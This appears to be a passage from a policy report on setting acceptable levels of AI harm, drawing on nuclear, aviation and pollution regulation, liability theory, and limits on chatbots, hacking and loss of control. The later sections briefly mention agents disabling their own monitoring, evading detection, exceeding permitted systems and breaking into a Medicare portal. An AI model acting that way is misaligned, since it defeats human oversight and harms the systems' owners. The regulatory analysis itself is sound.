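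A national average can hide large losses in one group. If people over 70 make up 15 per cent of adults but suffer 60 per cent of the losses, they lose an average of $40 each when the average for all adults is $10. For PM2.5, EPA similarly had to choose between protecting the typical resident and protecting people near the monitor with the highest readings. A fraud standard could include a separate ceiling for the worst-affected age group.

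The catastrophe standard uses a probability because a count of events would be zero in almost every year, whether or not the models were safe. It also applies to each model separately. If 100 frontier models are running and each just meets the limit, the combined risk is about 1 in 100 a year. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, a regulator would have to hold each model to 1 in a million, and tighten that limit as companies released more models. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts in Oxford, points out that discussions of AI risk often focus on individual companies, although society accepts the risk from all of them together.

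The choice of level also depends on how broadly the standard defines the harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from rocket launches. US rules used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90 in a million. If an AI regulator replaced a limit of 1 in 10,000 for all catastrophes with the same limit for each of ten scenarios, it would loosen the standard tenfold even though the stated number stayed the same.

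With only one pair of numbers, an event that kills 1,000 people also counts the same as one that kills a billion. Regulators in other fields often set several pairs, with lower probabilities for higher death tolls. If ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely, a limit of 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths implies a limit of 1 in 10 billion for a billion deaths.

Finally, the standard needs a baseline, because fraud and terrorism existed before AI. Both drafts try to count only harm involving AI, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large increase in risk. If each new model is allowed to add 5 per cent to the risk from the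 one before, the risk can double after about 14 releases, even though every release passes.

### Acceptable risk in other industries

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and dangerous cargo have had to choose such numbers for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected examples.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
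| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable levels in the last two rows differ by a factor of 100,000. Differences in how the British and the Swiss value a life probably don't explain a gap that large. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits. An AI regulator could also copy a limit, but it would have to explain why it chose that industry.

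Many of these fields use two limits. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit. If the risk is between the two, the operator has to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. American radiation rules contain a similar principle, but the US nuclear regulator is preparing to abandon it after a push by President Trump, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

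### The nuclear safety goals of 1986

American nuclear regulators avoided the question of how safe was safe enough until the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which a presidential commission told them to explain their philosophy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* tells the story of what followed. In 1986, after a two-year trial, the Commission (NRC) adopted the general goal that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. It supported this with two numbers:

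- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

If an American's chance of dying in an accident is about 5 in 10,000 a year, the first number works out to 5 in 10 million. Nobody can observe a risk that small, so the NRC also uses limits on earlier events in an accident. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and if it does, the containment building should have no more than a 1 in 10 chance of failing. Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage by analysing pumps and valves, which is much easier than estimating deaths in the next town.

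The commissioners use even these limits only to judge whether their regulations as a whole are strict enough. Each plant has to comply with the regulations, but meeting the limits is not a condition for a licence, because the commissioners decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain for that. An AI regulator could likewise use a tolerated probability of catastrophe to check whether its testing and security rules are strict enough, rather than to approve or reject a particular model.

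The goals would also be less useful for AI in other ways. The NRC left out sabotage when it drafted them in 1983 because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. For AI, the same exclusion would leave out attacks by terrorists and hackers, who are behind many of the scenarios that worry governments. The goals also set no limit on land contamination. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, NRC staff offered to explore one, but the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead.

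Both numbers also limit the risk to each person, regardless of how many people are exposed. If 10,000 people live within a mile of a reactor, an annual risk of 5 in 10 million each means one expected death every 200 years. If an AI model exposes 340 million Americans to the same individual risk, it means 170 expected deaths a year. A model that can reach everyone therefore needs a limit on total harm as well.

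### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, want AI companies and regulators to set risk thresholds, which they define as limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm rather than on a model's capabilities. For example, a risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may increase the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

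They don't think the estimates are reliable enough to decide by themselves whether a company may release a model. They recommend that companies first choose a risk threshold, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. The yearly risk without AI is

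20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. If a model may add at most 1 in 10,000, it may increase each group's chance of success by half, so the capability threshold is an increase of 50 per cent. A model that quadrupled the chance would add

20 × 0.00003 = 0.0006

which is six times the limit. Its developer could release it only with safeguards that stopped at least five of every six groups from getting its help.

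The answer depends heavily on the number of groups. If there are 200, the threshold falls from a 50 per cent increase to a 5 per cent increase. A company is unlikely to know that number, and an intelligence agency that does may know little about the model. Koessler and colleagues list this split in knowledge among the reasons AI risks are hard to estimate.

A risk threshold still has advantages over a capability threshold that a company chooses by instinct. The company can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so that it doesn't spend heavily on one while neglecting a larger risk from the other. It is also free to find cheaper or better safeguards. And if it has chosen its limit in advance, it will find it harder to declare a risk acceptable once a model is ready to sell. It may be tempted to lower its estimate of the risk instead, so Koessler and colleagues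 suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack.

Caputo and colleagues propose sorting models into tiers by expected harm, each with its own required precautions. In their illustration, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable. They think cybersecurity is a good place to start, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and organisations already report many attacks. For harms that are hard to quantify, such as damage to fundamental rights, they would define the tiers by describing scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues report that other researchers have built numerical risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack.

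Companies have been slower to change, and Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that they still mostly used capability thresholds to define acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The framework ruled out some risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and had no criterion for misalignment.

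### Why a clean record proves little

A regulator cannot enforce the catastrophe standard by waiting to see what happens. As with failures in a safeguard test, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n model-years is (1 − p)^n, where p is now each model's yearly probability of causing one. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn). The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

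e^(−pn) = 0.05

pn = ln 20 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per model per year would take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 300 years with 100 models running. A single catastrophe in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 model-years.

Suppose the regulator copied the three-year average from the PM2.5 standard. Three years without a catastrophe across 100 models would show only that the risk per model is below 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, there would still be a 74 per cent chance of three years without a catastrophe, and the regulator would probably report that every company had complied.

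Even 30,000 model-years might not be enough, because the formula treats each one as a repeat of the same trial. The models of 2030 will be more capable than those of 2026, and more people will have learned how to misuse them, so a safe record with earlier models is poor evidence that later ones will be safe.

Aviation has the same problem, since showing a failure rate of 1 in a billion per flight-hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers get around this by testing parts separately. If an aircraft has three independent systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 1 in a billion. An AI developer may have three safeguards that each fail against 1 attack in 1,000. But if the same attacks defeat all three, the combined failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are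 independent, and an attacker will look for a way to defeat all the safeguards at once.

### Estimating a risk nobody has observed

Without enough observations, a regulator has to rely on risk models, expert judgement and near misses. A risk model breaks a catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the organism, growing enough of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

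The errors multiply along with the probabilities. Suppose the central estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the estimate for each of the five steps could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is typically a factor of about 12:

3^√5 ≈ 12

The true risk could then easily be anywhere from 1 in 1.2 million to about 1 in 8,000, and the upper end exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the experts are too optimistic about every step, perhaps because they all underestimate the same technology, the combined error is a factor of 3^5, or 243, and the risk is about 1 in 400.

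Reactors are much better understood than AI models, but estimates of their risk have also been unstable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. The newer one, Watts Bar, was originally estimated to be 13 times as likely as the other to have an accident. The revised estimate was only twice as likely.

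Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. But someone has to estimate what share of near misses become catastrophes, and that estimate can determine whether the risk appears to exceed the limit. Suppose regulators record ten near misses in 300 model-years. If 1 in 1,000 near misses becomes a catastrophe, the risk is about 1 in 30,000 per model-year, well within the limit. If 1 in 100 does, the risk is about 1 in 3,000, more than three times the limit. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that voluntary incident databases may contain the events that got the most attention, rather than the most likely or most severe.

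Regulators can still use the estimates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm from AI, but argue that evidence for policy should include modelling and simulation as well as harm that has already happened. If regulators relied only on observed catastrophes, several would have to happen before the data were good. A cautious regulator could require the upper end of the estimate to meet the limit. With a twelvefold error, a company would then need a central estimate of about 1 in 120,000 to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. The company would therefore have a reason to pay for research that narrows the range.

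### What existing rules leave open

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

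These definitions specify the harm but not how often it may happen. A lawyer could argue either that a 1 in 10,000 chance of 51 deaths is material or that it isn't. The single-incident requirement also excludes most harms that occur frequently. If criminals used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold.

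California may have been wise not to choose a frequency yet. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in ineffective policies, while acting too late leaves people exposed to serious harm. The evidence that the law generates should help with this dilemma, but legislators can't determine which probability to tolerate from evidence about probabilities alone. They will eventually have to choose one or leave the choice to somebody else.

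The European Union leaves much of the choice of an acceptable level of risk to the companies. Those that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to write criteria for acceptable risk, assess each model against them, and use the result to decide whether to go ahead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must choose the level beforehand so that they can't adjust it to suit a model they want to release. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the risk tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and companies must publish summaries of their frameworks. Anderljung, who helped propose risk thresholds, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups.

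The Code also asks companies to estimate risk, but they may give a category such as "moderate" instead of a probability. Companies may rate the same risk differently, so a regulator could not add up the risks from different companies. The Code requires a safety margin to cover weak tests, failed safeguards and later improvements in the model, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often lack one. METR (2025) has written a template framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53, which should at least make companies' decisions easier to compare.

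Setting the acceptable level of harm in advance is better than deciding it on the day of release, but a company can do this and still choose a lax level.

### Who should choose the level

AI companies are badly placed to decide how much harm is acceptable, because they earn the money from a release while other people bear most of the harm. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers. In American aviation, the government decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen, and manufacturers must show that their aircraft meet the limit.

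If officials don't understand the technology well enough to estimate the risk, companies and outside testers can help, but they shouldn't decide how much risk is tolerable. A legislator doesn't need to know how reinforcement learning works to have an opinion about a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths. But most people find such small probabilities hard to think about, so a regulator could ask a panel of citizens to compare them with familiar risks such as driving. The NRC took public comments on its draft goals and tried them out for two years before adopting them.

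The objection that no single country has the right to choose an acceptable level of harm is harder to answer. An American regulator might accept a risk from an American model for the sake of American jobs, but the victims could be Nigerians who can't vote in the United States. People near a nuclear reactor can at least vote in the country that licensed it. An international agreement would be the proper answer. Until there is one, a national regulator could give foreign deaths the same weight as domestic ones.

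### Whether benefits may count

EPA may not consider cost when it sets an air standard, and a similar rule for AI would stop a regulator from considering the diseases a model might help to cure. Koessler and colleagues think larger benefits can justify a looser limit. That seems right in principle, because a regulator who ignored benefits would have no reason to allow any risk, and zero risk would mean no frontier models.

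Companies could use speculative benefits to justify almost any harm. If a company says its next model will save 100,000 lives a year, even a catastrophe that is certain to kill 1,000 people would seem acceptable. Caputo and colleagues want benefits to count, but think they are still too hard to measure for a useful comparison with the harms.

A regulator could limit the problem by counting only the benefits that a safer alternative would lose. If approved laboratories could use the model for drug research while the public used a version with stricter safeguards, most of those 100,000 lives would be saved either way, so they would not justify the extra risk of an open release. The nuclear regulator's advisers used a similar comparison in 1980. They did not count the electricity itself as a benefit of nuclear power, because coal could supply it too. They estimated that coal pollution killed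 between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear power.

The regulator should also weigh benefits when it sets the acceptable level of harm for all models, not when a company applies to release a particular one. By then the company has already paid to develop the model and has a strong incentive to exaggerate its benefits.

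### Whether a published tolerance would license harm

Governments and companies already tolerate some fraud, and a company that releases a model accepts some chance of disaster whether or not it writes down a number. Publishing a limit of $10 per adult for AI-assisted fraud would let people argue that it is too high. The limit could look like permission to let criminals steal up to that amount, but it need not change anyone's legal rights. Fraud would still be a crime below the limit, and the law could allow victims to sue a careless developer even in a year when total losses stayed within the limit.

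Companies may stop reducing risk once they reach the limit. Air pollution law dealt with this problem by requiring new plants to install good pollution controls even where the air was clean. An AI regulator could similarly require companies to keep reducing risk below the limit wherever they can do so at reasonable cost. Critics of this "reasonably practicable" test say it is vague and discourages innovation. The regulator could make it less vague by publishing a list of safeguards it considers reasonable and updating the list every few months.

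For some harms, no tolerance is appropriate. A rule that allowed an employer's AI system to reject 1 in 1,000 applicants because of their race would be offensive, and the low rate would not matter to the rejected applicants. A regulator could still use such a rate to decide which systems to inspect first, while treating every case as unlawful.

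## Which kinds of AI harm suit which kind of limit

Once a government has decided how much harm to accept, it has to choose how to hold companies to that level. The economists Steven Shavell and Martin Weitzman worked out much of the theory behind this choice in the 1970s and 1980s. They had accidents and pollution in mind, but the theory applies fairly well to AI.

### Before the harm or after it

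A government can impose safety rules before an accident, or it can make whoever caused the accident pay afterwards (liability). Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors in choosing between them: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it did, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run. Companies often know their own risks best, which favours liability. But the threat of a lawsuit is weak if the company would go bankrupt before paying in full or if nobody could trace the harm to it.

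Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts this into mathematics. As an illustration, suppose that an AI developer that spends x million dollars on safety has a 1/x chance of causing an accident. An accident at a small developer would do $100 million of harm, and one at a large developer would do $10 billion. The best amount to spend is the x that minimises

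x + h/x

where h is the harm in millions of dollars. The answer is √h, or $10 million for the small developer and $100 million for the large one. The table compares this ideal with three realistic rules. It assumes that only one accident in four leads to a lawsuit, and that the regulator can't tell the two developers apart and has to require the same spending from both.

| Rule | Small developer spends | Large developer spends | Total spending and expected harm |
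|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $10m | $100m | $220m |
| Liability alone | $5m | $50m | $275m |
| Required spending alone | $71m | $71m | $284m |
| $10m minimum plus liability | $10m | $50m | $270m |

Of the three realistic rules, combining a required minimum with liability does best. The minimum makes the small developer take more care, and the threat of lawsuits still leads the large one to take much more care than the minimum requires. Shavell finds that using both is generally best, and that the required minimum can then be lower than it would be without liability. The exception is when companies have so little to lose in court that liability adds nothing.

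Catastrophes come close to that exception. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three levels of safety spending, and his figures imply the following expected costs if it has to pay for any harm it causes.

| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
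|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.4bn |

The developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so it does best by spending the least on safety, which is the worst choice for society. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, because extra safety spending can then protect the company from liability. But he thinks any kind of liability discourages developers from investigating dangers and disclosing what they find. In 2024 he argued that detailed safety rules might be premature and that lawsuits were the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks rules that apply before harm occurs are urgent, because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

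A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make all frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company couldn't pay for, much as American insurers cover the claims on a failed competitor. This would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, but a bad enough catastrophe could bankrupt all of them. One advantage of liability over safety rules, as the research organisation LawAI points out, is that courts can assign blame afterwards without anyone having agreed beforehand on how much risk is acceptable.

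### How steeply the harm rises

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asks whether a government should fix the quantity of something, as a pollution limit does, or set a price on it, as a charge like Segerson's does. If the government knew every cost and benefit, the two would give the same result. In practice it is unsure what prevention costs. A limit then guarantees the amount of harm but might be ruinously expensive, while a charge caps the cost of preventing each unit but might allow more harm than expected.

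Let C be how much more each further unit of harm costs to prevent than the one before, and H how much more damage each further unit does than the one before. If σ is the typical error in the government's estimate of the cost of preventing one more unit, Weitzman's main result says that the advantage of a charge over a limit is approximately

σ²(C − H) / 2C²

Suppose σ is $4 million and C is $2 million. The charge is better by $2 million if H is $1 million, but the limit is better by $16 million if H is $10 million. The formula is lopsided because a charge can go badly wrong when harm rises steeply. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where it would be foolish to offer a price for flights and hope that enough pilots turn up.

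Fraud is a good candidate for a charge, since the thousandth theft of $2,000 does about as much damage as the first. A charge suits break-ins to hospital computer systems less well, because damage rises quickly once no specialists are left to restore them. The case for a firm limit is very strong when the harm is a catastrophe that nobody could undo. Charges also work better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and they use similar methods.

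Weitzman notes a practical exception for open-pit mines, where it is nearly impossible to measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground but easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Much AI harm is similarly hard to measure. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the original test to pollution that crosses borders. If the uncertainties in different places are independent, each government can still choose by comparing its own costs and benefits.

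### Four questions to ask about a harm

These theories suggest four questions for choosing a limit on AI. The first is whether anyone can observe the harm in time, because ambient standards and lawsuits both start from harm that has already happened. The second is whether the harm is reversible. A bank can refund stolen money a year later, so slow correction is tolerable for fraud but not for deaths.

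A lawsuit requires someone to trace the harm to a company, but a limit on how a model behaves in tests does not. A compute limit is useful only if training compute predicts the harm reasonably well. The table gives rough answers for three harms.

| Question | Psychological harm from chatbots | Intrusion into computer systems | Loss of control over an advanced system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone see it in time? | Single cases, yes; slow trends, only after years | Often weeks late, sometimes never | Perhaps not |
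| Is it reversible? | Often, but not a death | Systems, yes; leaked data, no | Probably not |
| Can anyone trace it? | Often, from chat logs | Yes, if the developer runs the model | Probably, but nobody could pay |
| Does training compute predict it? | Hardly | Partly | Partly, and little else is available before training |

People who disagree about where to regulate AI often have different harms in mind.

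### Inputs or outcomes

Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, argues that rules about outcomes can't weigh benefits against harms. A model that explains things well can tutor a child or instruct a criminal, and the developer can't easily prevent the second use without losing the first. A court that holds the developer liable for helping the criminal gives it no credit for tutoring children. As AI spreads, Leicht expects each affected group to demand a rule against the harm it sees, and hardly anyone to lobby for the benefits these rules would prevent.

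He would therefore regulate inputs, a term he uses broadly to cover the companies that build models, control of data and compute, and research on making models reliable. His argument therefore isn't an argument for a compute cap. He accepts that his approach would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that a stricter law might prevent.

Limits on inputs, however, make the same trade-off less precisely. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) has a section headed "More Upstream Interventions are More Blunt". A compute cap would weaken both an AI tutor and a criminal's AI assistant, while a limit on dangerous answers might restrict only the criminal's assistant. A regulator could also weigh the benefits when choosing the acceptable level of harm. Leicht would presumably reply that politicians facing a scandal won't do this calmly. His argument is convincing for job losses, where the same event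 is often both the harm and the benefit, but much less so for advice on making bioweapons, which very few customers need.

One of his examples actually supports an ambient standard. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, he says, no single product launch was responsible, so judging products one at a time would have missed the problem. He is probably right, but a regular survey of all teenagers might have detected the harm.

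### Defending the target

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most defences against misuse downstream of the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that a model asked for a persuasive email can't detect whether it will be used for marketing or for phishing, a fraud that tricks people into handing over passwords. An email filter has more information because it can check the sender, the links and thousands of similar messages. LawAI describes the choice between downstream defences and limits on the model itself as one between "armor the sheep" and "defang the wolves".

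Downstream defences work no matter who built the model. An email filter stops a message whether it was written by an open-weight model from abroad or by a model on an American company's servers. These defences also leave the model's useful abilities intact.

But some targets are hard to protect in time. A software company can fix a flaw within days, while developing a vaccine and vaccinating a whole population takes far longer. If a system escapes its developer's control inside the company, it does so before any downstream defence applies. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that limits on models fail too, especially once the weights are public, so society needs the defences anyway. That is a good reason to fund better defences now, but not to rely on them alone.

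### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large AI developers as companies rather than regulate particular models or uses. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI to banking, where a failure in the bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory.

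A rule about models would miss several dangers. A developer might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, if one is a capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens and the other is weak but has that knowledge. Compute thresholds had already missed important models by 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

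A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. Dangerous models that are cheap to train are a harder problem. At the rental prices used earlier, a company could do four training runs of 10^26 FLOP for $840 million and stay under the $1 billion line. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those models. They still think the leading companies would need separate rules, because the newest risks would appear at those companies first.

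Their proposal also settles only whom to regulate, and they deliberately leave open whether a covered company should only have to publish its safety practices or should face inspections like those at a nuclear plant. A government that adopted the proposal would still have to choose between limits on models, compute and harm.

### Government goals and private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that a government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, monitor the company and impose penalties. The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

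The scheme is meant to solve two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write good rules for AI, while standards written by industry leave decisions about values to people whom voters can't remove. Private regulators could attract engineers and investors, and could build AI tools that check a company's systems continuously. Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate, but the division of labour makes sense because citizens are entitled to decide how much fraud is too much and don't need to know how to detect it.

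A private regulator that wants customers has a reason to be lenient with them. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They reply that officials would have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies, and could limit each regulator's market share. Neither point helps much at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, about as many as the proposed regulators, and Hadfield and Clark accept that competition between regulators is hard to sustain when there are only a few companies to regulate.

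The scheme also depends on outcomes that the government can measure, so it could work well for fraud. For biological weapons, however, nobody can wait for the outcome. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a group of experts should instead judge whether a private regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model doesn't help terrorists.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers certified by a private body would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This protection would probably persuade many developers to join, but it gives up some of the benefit of combining rules with liability. In the two-developer example, a large company that was safe from lawsuits would have no reason to spend more than the $10 million minimum.

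### Psychological harm from chatbots

An ambient standard could, for example, cap new cases of depression linked to chatbot use among teenagers. It would catch the slow, cumulative effects that concern Leicht, including those that no single company caused. It would miss rare harms unless the surveys were enormous, and it couldn't show which company should change its product. The direct cost would be modest by the standards of the AI industry, but a study that follows teenagers for a year would produce results too late to protect its participants.

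A limit on the model's behaviour would act sooner. Testers could simulate conversations with distressed users and count how often the model encouraged self-harm or agreed with a delusion. According to Hadfield and Clark, Chinese technical standards already require a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The limit on wrongful refusals matters here because a chatbot that ends every conversation about sadness would fail to help people who might have benefited from talking. But a 5 per cent failure rate would be far too high for conversations about suicide. Tests of single replies would also miss a dependence that builds up over months.

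Compute limits would prevent almost none of the harm from companion apps. DeepSeek-V3 can run such an app and is below every threshold now in law. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent new models of that size, but it would leave existing ones in use and deprive everyone of better models for medicine and engineering.

Lawsuits are more useful for this harm than for the other two, because families can identify the product and often have the chat logs. According to Ramakrishnan, several families allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into about a week before it released the model involved. A court case can force a company to produce evidence that no survey would reveal. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find for a family that proves the model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a suicide, without further proof that the company was careless. A limit on the model, backed by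 lawsuits, seems the best fit, with surveys to look for harm that the tests missed.

### Intrusion into computer systems

An ambient standard for break-ins would need a count that doesn't depend on developers or victims noticing them. A public agency could run decoy servers that look like ordinary hospitals or businesses and record every attack on them. This would be the closest equivalent to an air monitor, since the agency would own the instrument and could keep it the same from year to year. The decoys would show whether attacks in general were becoming more frequent or more skilful, but they often wouldn't show whether the attacker used AI, and would seldom identify the model. They would also miss attacks aimed at a specific target, such as the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent broke into.

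A limit on the model would catch more of what developers can control. It could cap how often a model helps with an illegal attack and how often an agent goes beyond the systems it has permission to use. Such a limit should cover internal use too, because the worst incidents of 2026 began there. It would miss open-weight models whose safeguards someone has removed.

The main drawback of a strict refusal limit is that it would hinder defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. Anthropic has said that one of its models found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The limit would stop a hospital's security staff from using such a model to find flaws before criminals did. Developers could reduce this harm by giving verified defenders access first, which also gives Narayanan and Kapoor's downstream defences time to work.

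A limit on training compute would delay the most capable hacking models, but it would slow both attackers and defenders. It would also miss an attacker who lets an existing model work on one target for longer. For hacking, a compute limit is mainly useful for identifying the new models that need testing before anyone connects them to the internet.

### Loss of control over an advanced system

An ambient standard is nearly useless for a harm whose first clear measurement might be a catastrophe. Regulators could count near misses, such as agents that disable their own monitoring, and an increase would be a serious warning. But a year without recorded near misses might mean only that the models had become better at avoiding detection.

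If the tests worked, a limit on the model's behaviour would be the most precise, because it would stop only those powerful models that their developers couldn't control. METR's review of Anthropic's evidence suggests that the tests don't yet work well enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous tendencies would probably arise during training, when they are hardest to assess. A regulator that required proof of control would therefore stop nearly every new model.

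A compute cap is attractive mainly because it doesn't depend on understanding the model. It would stop the largest training runs before they began, but it would miss models that became dangerous through better algorithms. Society would also lose the benefits of every model above the cap, including the safe ones. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends mostly on the probability of disaster. Suppose it costs society $500 billion in lost benefits and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. It is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would do more than $50 trillion of damage. If it lowers the chance by ten points, the damage need only exceed $5 trillion. People who expect AI to kill everyone would accept the cap in both cases, but people who put the risk at one in a million would reject it.

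Under Weitzman's theory, a firm limit is better when harm jumps suddenly, but the limit doesn't have to be on compute. Regulators could also limit how a company uses an untested model, for instance by barring the model from running research or controlling its own monitoring. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach fits well here, because inspectors would look at the company's security, staff and internal use of AI as well as the model. If such a model escaped, even a court that blamed the right company couldn't make the company pay for the harm.

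### Combining the limits

Since every limit misses something, a regulator would probably use several. The 1990 rules for toxic air pollutants required controls first and a check on the remaining risk eight years later. An AI regulator could keep that order but shorten the interval. It could require each developer to release a model only with safeguards that match the best in use, then check for remaining harm 30 days later. The later check would catch harms that nobody had thought to test for. This combination suits chatbots and break-ins but not loss of control, where the later check could come too late.

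Compute is a crude measure, but this matters less when a compute threshold only triggers testing. If ten of 100 new models were dangerous, the threshold might pick out eight of those ten and 20 harmless models. If testing costs $2 million a model, the developers of the harmless models would waste $40 million in total, whereas a cap at the same level would ban all 20 of those models.

The threshold still misses two dangerous models. A regulator could reduce that number by also covering every model from a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research, which would bring in small but capable models such as o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such combined triggers as a sensible intermediate step. A small company with an unusually efficient method could still escape both triggers, so the regulator would need the power to add individual models to the list, as the European Commission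 has.

Regulators could also use data on harm to tighten the limits on models. Suppose the target is 10,000 harmful replies a day across all developers, and the count reaches 20,000. The regulator could halve the failure rate it allows for each model without working out which reply hurt whom.

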